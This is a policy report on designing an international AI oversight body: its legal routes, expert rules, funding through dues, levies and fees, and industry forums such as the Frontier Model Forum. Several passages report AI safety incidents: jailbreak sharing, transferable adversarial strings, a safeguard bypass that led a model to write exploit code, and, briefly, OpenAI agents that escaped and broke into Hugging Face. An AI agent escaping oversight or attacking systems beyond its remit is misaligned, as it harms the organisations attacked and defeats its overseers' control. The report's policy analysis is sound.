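Chesterman and Hall want an International AI Agency that represents the whole world but starts with whoever is willing. They consider the United States and China essential in the long run, but would not let them "hold the entire process hostage at the outset". They suggest that Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could provide the early momentum. Scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies would join too.

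Members of such a coalition could share reports, train assessors, and require tests before a company sold a model in their markets. The testing requirement would affect American and Chinese developers whether or not their governments joined. But the coalition could not inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou without permission, so it might learn about a dangerous model only once it was on sale.

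Waiting could also reduce the agency's influence. If the United States and China eventually write their own rules, an agency that already has trained staff and tested procedures would have a better chance of influencing those rules than one that is still a proposal.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China agreed to little more than further talks in autumn 2026. Their senior officials met on 20 September and pledged to keep discussing AI safety, according to The Straits Times. After Trump and Xi met later that week, Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

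The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America found no written record of the promise Bessent described about military decisions, so nobody can hold either government to specific wording.

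The incident channel is probably the most valuable result for a WHO-style body, because it could become a way to report emergencies. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1987, when they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to notify each other of events such as missile launches. The American centre later exchanged notifications with dozens of other governments. An AI channel could grow in the same way if both sides used it and then let other governments connect.

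Compulsory testing would be harder to agree on. An executive order that Trump signed in June lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Participants in their discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two powers first cooperated on something narrow, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, to which both countries belong, may offer another setting for such cooperation. Libnanews reports that Britain plans to give AI a prominent place in its presidency.

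### Treaty, resolution or gradual growth

Governments could found the body by signing a new treaty, passing a General Assembly resolution or extending an existing organisation. The table shows the time from the first formal proposal or commitment until each body or its new rules began to operate.

| Example | Legal route | Proposed | Founding text agreed | In operation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
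| WHO | New treaty | Spring 1945 | July 1946 | April 1948 | About 3 years |
| IAEA | New treaty | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | About 3½ years |
| UN Panel | General Assembly resolution | September 2024 | August 2025 | March 2026 | About 1½ years |
| Current International Health Regulations | Growth of an existing body | 1995 | 2005 | 2007 | About 12 years |

Of these routes, only a treaty can create entirely new duties for states, such as admitting inspectors. Work could begin while parliaments consider the treaty. An Interim Commission did the WHO's work until 1948 and helped Egypt fight a cholera epidemic in 1947. Governments could give an interim AI commission temporary staff and a limited budget on the day they signed.

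The number of ratifications needed matters as much as the speed of the negotiations. The WHO's constitution needed ratification by 26 UN members to take effect. The IAEA's statute needed 18 countries, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so the agency could not begin without some of the main nuclear powers. China's organisation needs only three ratifications, so it can start early, but Magliveras warns that its future will be in doubt if few other countries join.

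An AI treaty could set a separate condition for each of the body's powers. It might allow assessment to begin after 15 countries from any region had ratified, but trade restrictions only once members accounted for most of the world market in AI. If nothing could happen until both the United States and China ratified, either could prevent the body from existing.

American law creates a further obstacle, because a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress approved WHO membership in 1948 by a joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each house, and reserved the right to leave on a year's notice. Joining an AI body this way would be easier than joining by treaty, but the country's departure from the WHO shows that leaving would also be easy.

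The General Assembly can act faster because a resolution needs no ratification. It could create a secretariat, appoint experts and ask governments to report incidents, but it could not require them to report. It can also later abolish what it has created. Tanner and colleagues note that the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

Expanding an existing body is the least predictable route. The WHO spent a decade revising its disease rules, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 gave governments a reason to finish. For AI, the obvious starting point is the evaluators' network, which Chesterman and Hall want to give a permanent global home. Its members could adopt common procedures without a treaty, but they would need one to demand access to a company's records.

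The legal scholar Jianyun Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog, suggests a framework treaty with general principles, followed by protocols that add firmer duties as countries become ready. A facility for evaluating frontier models could have its own protocol and voting rules. The framework approach worked quickly for the ozone layer, where governments agreed on a framework in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. It was slower for the climate, where the framework dates from 1992 and the first protocol with binding targets took effect in 2005, without the United States. A framework for AI would therefore need a deadline for its first protocol.

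### Choosing the experts

Governments would vote on the rules, but individual experts would judge the models. The proposed body could recruit these experts through an open call, as the UN Panel did, and then have an independent committee check each candidate's competence and interests against published criteria. The head of the body would propose a list, which the council could accept or reject only as a whole, so no government could remove a single critic. Experts would serve one fixed term, so they would not have to please anyone to win reappointment.

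The UN Panel's limit of two members per nationality suits a broad scientific review, but it would exclude many of the best candidates from the teams that test models, because so much frontier research takes place in the United States and China. It would be better to choose testers for their skill and require that most of each team come from outside the developer's country.

Conflicts of interest are harder to manage in AI than in most sciences, because companies employ so many of the leading researchers and often pay them partly in shares. An expert with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $200,000 by voting for a finding that cut the share price by 10%. Disclosing the shareholding would warn readers but would not remove the temptation, so the rules should bar experts with some interests and only require disclosure of others. The table gives one possible set of rules.

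| Interest | Rule |
|---|---|
| A current job, shares or share options at a frontier developer | Excluded from the panel, but may give evidence |
| Such a job within the past two years | Excluded from cases about that company or its direct competitors |
| Grants, consulting fees or free computing from a developer within the past four years | Disclosed publicly; excluded from cases about that developer if the value is large |
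| A post in a government or a national testing institute | Disclosed; excluded from cases about that country's developers |
| Published opinions about how dangerous AI is | Disclosed, but no reason for exclusion |

The four-year period follows the WHO's practice of requiring advisers to declare commercial interests from the previous four years. The table includes competitors because a former employee of one company might gain from a harsh finding against another. Having opinions about the subject should not disqualify anyone, because that would exclude the people who have thought hard about it.

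These exclusions would deprive the panel of a lot of knowledge. It could recover some of it by following IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, which can bring in "invited specialists" who have essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest. They answer questions and contribute to the discussion, but may not write about the cancer evidence or take part in the final evaluation. An engineer from an AI company could explain how its monitoring works and then leave before the panel reached its conclusion. Guterres has already encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the UN Panel, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

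The body should publish its experts' names and interests before they begin work. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to shield them from outside pressure. In 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that experts who had helped write earlier WHO guidance on pandemics had received money from companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. A later review found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy, which had made the suspicion much harder to dispel.

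## Who would pay for it?

Rules on shareholdings would limit the influence of money on individual experts. The body would also need its own income, and whoever provided it could pressure the assessors by threatening to withdraw it. The WHO recently lost its largest funder in this way.

### How the WHO pays its way

The WHO's two-year budget for 2024–25 totalled $6.83 billion (WHO, *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025*, 2025). This included a base budget of $4.97 billion for the organisation's regular work, and most of the rest was for emergency operations and polio. For 2026–27, member states approved a smaller base budget of $4.2 billion (WHO, 2025).

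Assessed contributions are dues that each member must pay under a formula based on its income and population. Voluntary contributions are whatever governments, foundations and others choose to give, often for a set purpose. In 2020–21, dues amounted to 16% of the approved budget. Member states agreed in 2022 to raise them in steps until they cover half of the base budget, by 2030–31 at the latest, and have since approved two increases of 20%.

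*Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (Anderson, 2025) puts membership dues at 40% of the WHO's current base budget. The WHO's own figures suggest about a third, because a 20% increase would raise dues from the $1,148 million originally due for 2024–25 to roughly $1,380 million. Budget cuts also make that share larger. The same dues would have covered only about a quarter of the $5.3 billion that the WHO first proposed.

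Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and one of seven candidates to lead the WHO, wants members' dues to cover more than half of its budget. CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* puts the cost at tens of thousands of dollars per member, which is far too low. Raising dues to half of a $4.2 billion budget would take about $360 million more a year, an average of nearly $2 million per member, though rich countries would pay most of it.

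Donors decide how the WHO spends much of its money. In March 2025 it could freely allocate only 42% of its base funding: 19% from dues, 14% from the overheads it charges on donors' projects, and 9% from gifts without conditions. The ten largest contributors provided 57% of all its funds.

Because of these conditions, the WHO could not move money from well-funded programmes to underfunded ones. As a result, it was $317 million short of what it needed to pay its existing staff, even though its base budget was 96% funded, including expected gifts. Its work on health services and particular diseases was fully funded, while its work on protecting people from health emergencies had 62% of the money budgeted for it.

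An AI body that relied on donations might have the same problem. A government worried about hackers would gladly pay for tests of cyberattack skills, but few donors would want to pay for a duty officer who may wait months for an alarm.

### The American withdrawal

In July 2020, Donald Trump first gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO, and Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal six months later. Trump tried again on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. After the required year's notice, the United States formally left on 22 January 2026, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet*.

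CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states' political influence. In his withdrawal order, Trump also complained about how much the US paid, saying that China paid nearly 90% less despite its much larger population.

The United States stopped funding the WHO long before its membership ended. The WHO wrote off $259 million in unspent American gifts and reduced the dues it expected for 2024–25 by $261 million. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* puts the immediate gap at about $600 million and reports that the United States had provided nearly a fifth of the budget. It had provided more in some programmes, including 34% of emergency funding and 75% of the money for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases.

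The terms on which the United States joined the WHO also required it to pay its dues for its final year before leaving. It has not paid for 2024 or 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026) puts the debt at about $260 million, and Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* puts it at about $280 million. In response, the Assembly decided to suspend the United States' vote from May 2027, although the United States says it has already left.

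The WHO's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025) cuts the base budget of the Geneva headquarters by 23% from the previous two years, and the regional offices' base budgets by 14% or 15%. Swissinfo reports that the WHO expected to shrink from 9,401 staff in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026.

Days after Tedros declared the Ebola emergency in Congo and Uganda in May 2026, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that the WHO's contingency fund held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. The fund pays for the first response to an outbreak. A lack of money was probably not the main reason the epidemic grew, but the WHO had little to spend in the weeks when it would have helped most.

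Other funders filled part of the gap. China promised $500 million over five years and became the largest payer of dues, although The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) notes that its voluntary contributions stayed low in 2025. The Gates Foundation is now the largest single funder. By October 2026 the WHO had secured 95% of the money for its reduced budget, according to Anews' *Eastern Mediterranean hardest hit by attacks on healthcare, funding cuts* (2026). Tedros said the two increases in dues had lessened the damage, and asked for a third.

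### How much should any one country pay?

Compulsory dues are better than gifts because the organisation can spend them where it needs to, but nobody can make a government pay them. Sassmannshausen reports that the WHO collects only about 70% of its dues on time. An AI body would therefore have to assume that a large payer will one day stop, and keep enough in reserve to survive:

months of cover = months of spending in reserve ÷ share of income lost

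If a country that provided 20% of the body's budget stopped paying, a reserve of six months' spending would cover the gap for 30 months. If the country had provided 75%, the reserve would last eight months, which is hardly enough time to negotiate a new budget.

The second case is plausible. The International Maritime Organization charges its members largely by the size of their merchant fleets, so Liberia and Panama are among its biggest payers. An AI body could similarly charge by computing power, on the principle that countries with the most frontier AI create the most work. But the United States would then owe about three-quarters of the dues, based on its share of the largest AI supercomputers. Capping any country's share at, say, 15% would be less fair by that principle but much safer.

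Funding the body from the UN's regular budget would not avoid the problem, because the UN depends on the same large contributors. IISD reports that the UN's 2026 budget largely follows a proposal to cut spending by 15% and posts by almost 19%. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI, but ARY News' *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026) describes its purpose as spreading skills, data and affordable computing power, so it would not fund oversight.

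### What an AI body would cost

The cost depends mostly on whether the body tests models itself. Three existing organisations give a rough idea of the range. The dollar amounts are rounded.

| Organisation | Main work | Approximate yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Reviews published research | $10 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and studies how to make them safer | £66 million ($88 million) in 2025–26 |
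| IAEA, inspection work only | Checks nuclear sites and materials | €160 million ($185 million) |

The IPCC is cheap partly because it does not pay its authors. Universities and governments paid the salaries of the more than 700 scientists who worked on its last full assessment. Its small budget also makes lost funding easier to replace. When the United States stopped contributing about $2 million a year in 2017, Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would make up the difference, and the panel continued its work.

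The British institute's budget also understates its cost, because the institute can use government supercomputers funded from other budgets. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the civil service, but an experienced researcher at a frontier company can earn more than $1 million, including shares. A public body could not match this and would have to rely partly on people who would accept lower pay because they prefer the work.

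Computing would be the least predictable expense. Full tests of a new model could easily cost more than the roughly $400,000 worth of access METR received for its Hugging Face investigation, because testers would have to run long tasks many times, with and without safeguards.

The next table estimates the yearly cost of two versions of the proposed body. Every number in it is an assumption.

| | Reviews evidence only | Also tests models |
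|---|---|---|
| Technical specialists | None; unpaid experts write the reports | 250 at $440,000 each: $110 million |
| Other staff | 40 at $200,000 each: $8 million | 150 at $200,000 each: $30 million |
| Computing | Negligible | 40 models at $1 million each: $40 million |
| Trials with human volunteers | None | 10 at $3 million each: $30 million |
| Meetings, travel and secure sites | $4 million | $30 million |
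| Total | $12 million | $240 million |

The staff costs include pensions and other benefits. If specialists cost twice as much, the total for the testing body would rise to $350 million. If each model needed ten times as much computing, it would reach $600 million. On top of that, a force of data-centre inspectors as large as the IAEA's might add nearly $200 million.

These are modest sums for governments. The WHO's dues for 2026–27 come to almost $700 million a year, including the American share, which nobody expects to be paid. The testing body would cost about a third of that.

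### Five sources of money

The table asks of each source whether the payer could weaken the body by stopping payment.

| Source | Who could stop it? | How much would it hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| State dues | Any member government | A lot, if one country pays a fifth or more |
| A fee for each model tested | A developer, unless the law requires the test | A lot, because so few companies build frontier models |
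| A levy on revenue or computing | The government that collects it | A lot, if most of the companies are in one country |
| Philanthropy | The donor | Depends on the donor's share; a gift may also end when the donor's interests change |
| An endowment | Nobody, once it has the money | Very little, though bad investments could shrink it |

Fees can support an international organisation. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, gets more than 90% of its income from them, mainly from companies that want to protect inventions in many countries at once. AI developers would be less willing to pay, since a test may do nothing for them except reveal problems with their systems.

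To cover the whole $240 million, the body would have to charge $6 million for each of 40 models. That is not outlandish, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges more than $4 million to review a full application for a new drug. But a company that submitted ten of the 40 models would provide a quarter of the body's income. Fees would also not pay for assessing models that a company kept for its own use, unless the law required companies to submit those too.

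A levy would separate the payment from the test. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to a securities filing. At a rate of 0.1%:

0.001 × $17 billion × 4 quarters = $68 million a year

Four companies of that size could therefore pay for the testing body with 0.1% of their sales. The levy would have to be on revenue, because Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter and would have owed nothing under a levy on profits. Google and Meta would be harder to charge, since they earn most of their money from advertising and could dispute for years how much of their revenue comes from AI. A levy on advanced chips would avoid this dispute. Governments could collect it from the few companies that sell the chips, although it would also fall on buyers who never train a frontier model.

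The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds already work much like this. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member state pay into a common fund, and member governments report how much each company received. The United States never joined, and its absence would matter more for an AI fund.

Without American help, other countries could charge the levy on sales in their own markets, but Washington might retaliate. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

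Philanthropists can act faster than parliaments and might pay for the body's first year or two. According to Swissinfo, a 2025 study in *BMJ Global Health* found that the Gates Foundation gave the WHO about $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, nearly a tenth of its income. Third World Network, an advocacy group, argues that donors gain influence through secondments, lobbying and appointments as well as money. It points out that a former head of the Wellcome Trust, another large donor, now has a senior post at the WHO. That appointment alone is weak evidence of undue influence, since the WHO would want to hire such people even if Wellcome gave it nothing.

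The problem is more direct in AI. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. The body could accept money from Coefficient Giving for training or equipment, but it should not depend on that money to assess Anthropic's models.

An endowment passes the test best but is the hardest to raise. If the body spent 4% of the fund each year, it would need $6 billion to pay for testing, or $300 million to pay only for reviews. The Crop Trust, which supports the world's seed banks, has spent two decades building an endowment of roughly $300 million. AI companies could provide the $6 billion, but the body would have to immediately sell any shares they donated, because otherwise a finding that lowered a company's share price would also shrink the assessors' budget.

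### Would industry's money buy influence?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants an American testing body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. He says its money would "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing. The estimates above suggest that testing is expensive for a non-profit but that a group of governments could afford it, so expense alone is a weak reason to rely on industry. A better reason to charge companies is that they create the risk and earn the revenue, so taxpayers should not have to pay for checking their products.

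Medicines regulators have taken industry's money for decades. A 2022 *BMJ* investigation by Maryanne Demasi found that company fees provided 65% of the FDA's budget for reviewing drugs, 89% of the European Medicines Agency's budget and 96% of the Australian regulator's.

The United States introduced these fees in 1992, when companies were complaining about slow reviews. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's audit office. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that any extra harm from unsafe drugs had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

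The same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn from the market later or run into other serious safety problems. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, reviewers short of time approved drugs that they would otherwise have examined for longer. The fees may not be to blame, since Congress could have set the same deadlines and paid for the reviewers out of taxes.

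Companies get clearer influence from the way the United States renews the fees. The law authorizing them expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its new targets with the industry. The current version expires in September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the FDA would lose the money for much of its drug review staff, so the agency has a strong reason to reach an agreement that companies will support.

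Companies have also influenced what the FDA can spend the fees on. For the first ten years, the law did not let the agency use them to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale. Companies were paying for quicker approvals, and approvals did become quicker. An AI body funded by testing fees could likewise become very good at clearing models for release but neglect the incidents that happen afterwards.

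This evidence does not suggest that regulators routinely sell approvals to whoever pays. Influence is more likely when a company also chooses its examiner, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors instead, who received fixed pay from a common fund and had a sample of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pay alone.

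An AI body could adopt the whole arrangement. Companies would pay a levy into a common fund under a law with no expiry date, and the body would choose who tested each model. Capped dues from states would pay for incident reports, warnings and the permanent staff, so a dispute over the levy could delay tests but not stop the warnings. Companies could still lobby their governments to lower the levy, which is a good reason to build up the six-month reserve first.

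## What do the industry's safety forums do, and whom do they leave out?

AI companies fund the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit through which leading developers share safety practices and information about threats. In 2026, three of its members began planning a standards body for the industry, and six companies signed a list of safety promises at the White House.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

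Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the FMF in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF's executive director still named these six companies as its members in testimony to the US Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations. According to its *Our mission* page, members' fees fund it and their representatives sit on its board. The founders also planned an advisory board, which, according to an early version of the page, would include people from academia and civil society. By September 2026 the page no longer mentioned an advisory board.

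The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on advanced cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It says it does not lobby, but it does answer government consultations. Its *Publications* page lists its response to the consultation on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, along with papers on how companies should set capability thresholds.

To join the FMF, a company must be able to develop a frontier model or deploy one at scale. The FMF defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scores 50 on a benchmark and the best new model scores 80, a company whose new model scores 55 would still qualify. The FMF chose a broad definition so that more companies could contribute.

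The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets further conditions. An applicant must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish its guidelines for dealing with them. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's work and contribute money for at least three years. These are reasonable tests of a company's commitment, but an applicant's competitors control the organisation that applies them.

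### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

- Vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model.
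- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and only member companies receive the information. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share information or whether a warning has ever prevented harm.

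In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority within a set time after something goes wrong. A government that notifies the WHO of an outbreak is reporting an incident. The FMF's members have agreed only to this kind of sharing, so a company that kept an incident to itself would break no FMF deadline. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also notes that a developer may voluntarily brief a government, and wants clearer legal protection for companies that share information responsibly.

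Members have used the channel to protect their products as well as the public. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect Chinese companies "distilling" their models in April 2026. Distilling means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. It could be a safety risk because the copy may have the original's skills without its safeguards, but the three companies also have an obvious commercial interest in stopping it.

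### Who is outside

The conditions on capability and funding exclude most small developers. They also exclude universities and civil society groups, which can read the FMF's public papers but do not receive its members' warnings. The Partnership on AI has a much broader membership, but it has no comparable agreement to share secret information about threats.

TechCentral reported in July 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was the only major frontier laboratory outside the FMF. The company is capable enough to qualify, so either it has not wanted to join or it has not met the other membership conditions.

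TechCentral's description also leaves out China. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) would probably meet the FMF's 12-month definition, and the forum's published criteria do not mention nationality. But American companies would be reluctant to tell a Chinese rival how to get round their safeguards, especially while they use the same channel to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

Chinese companies have made promises elsewhere that are broadly similar to Western ones. Zhipu AI and xAI were among 16 companies that signed safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that they agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including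 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for serious dangers, create safety teams and disclose more about what their models can do. These commitments do not give Chinese and American companies a way to contact each other when one of them discovers an urgent threat.

### Should the group stay small?

Confidentiality is the main reason for keeping membership narrow. A working jailbreak is useful to an attacker until developers fix it, and each additional member is another possible source of a leak. Suppose, as an invented example, that each member has a 2% chance of leaking something important in a year, independently of the others:

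chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

With six members (n = 6) the chance is about 11%. With 60 it is about 70%.

Companies may also speak more frankly in a small group. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers would more readily approve sharing safety research with other laboratories than publishing it. Because members have similar systems, they can often act on a warning immediately, while a charity or a history department could do little with it.

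But members and non-members face some of the same threats. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to bypass the safeguards of open-weight models often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard too. An attacker can therefore practise on a non-member's model, and the non-member may be the first to notice the attack.

The victims of an incident may also be outside the forum. Hugging Face is not a member, so even if OpenAI had promptly told the FMF that its agents had escaped, the company they attacked would not have received the warning under the agreement. Leaving out potential victims is a more serious gap than the absence of any one developer, because an AI agent can break into almost any organisation's computers.

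Banks have shown that a much larger group can share sensitive warnings. FS-ISAC, which American financial companies founded in 1999, has thousands of members in dozens of countries. It gives each warning a colour-coded label showing how widely recipients may share it. Red warnings are only for the people directly involved, while those with the least restrictive label can go to anyone. The FMF could likewise keep the details of a jailbreak among a few developers and send a shorter warning to hosting companies and other likely victims. It plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

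### Hassabis's standards body

A dispute in June 2026 showed another limit of voluntary sharing. Amazon researchers bypassed a safeguard on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the model then found flaws in a piece of software and in one case wrote code to exploit them. The US government put Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, under export controls. Anthropic argued that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide and restored access only two weeks later.

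Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the FMF, so Amazon could have reported the jailbreak through it, and perhaps did. But members had agreed only to exchange such information, and nobody had the job of deciding how serious the flaw was.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed an American standards body that could make such judgements. He modelled it on FINRA, the private regulator of US brokerage firms. According to TechCentral, the body would test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers and for deceptive behaviour. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. AI companies would provide most of its funding.

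*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposed body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. This would include foreign and open-weight models, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The body could also slow the industry down if necessary.

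The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with its aims, but in June he had called for a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

Thirty days would probably be too short for an uplift study. A review tied to release would also have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, and the body could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights.

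Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept FINRA as a reasonable starting point but worry about industry funding. They compare it to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not fund whoever defines what counts as safe.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects to the voluntary stage of testing. TechCentral quotes him as arguing that comparable bodies in finance worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them, and that without such consequences "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis did intend the tests to become compulsory, but that would need the government's help.

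### Going ahead without the government

That help did not come. Citing The Information, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later The Information reported that the three companies planned to create the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight and by early 2027 at the latest.

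The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that the companies were still discussing whether the authority would test models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, as a possible chief executive. Krishnan had earlier told the *Financial Times* that there would be no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI.

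Without government backing, the authority would resemble FINRA much less than Hassabis's original plan did. Most firms that trade securities for the American public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, though its federal supervisor can overturn the penalties. The three AI companies had not said what their authority could do to a developer that broke its standards or refused to join.

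Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. He wanted solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry and with coordination between countries (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

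Cohere competes with these laboratories, so Gomez has a commercial reason to oppose rules they write. But Cohere later signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that he objects to company control rather than to cooperation.

Rules can also burden small companies more than large ones, even if nobody intends it. A $6 million testing fee would be 3% of annual revenue for a company that earns $200 million, but less than 0.01% for one that earns $68 billion. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups would help, though a medium-sized company might still have to pay.

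Established companies have sometimes misused standards to keep out competitors. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics company sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law. If established AI developers can decide which safety methods count, they may likewise favour methods that their own systems already use.

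### May competitors agree to slow down?

Antitrust law also limits the safety agreements companies can make. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that run those services in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of customers.

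In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue the companies illegally agreed to slow down together, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

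The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. American courts require more than evidence that competitors behaved alike, and four executives can publicly support the same idea without having agreed to anything with one another.

If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and a private group could not replace that policy with its own.

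Amodei had foreseen the problem and in his essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Chris Lehane, another OpenAI executive, also said the three companies could cooperate on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

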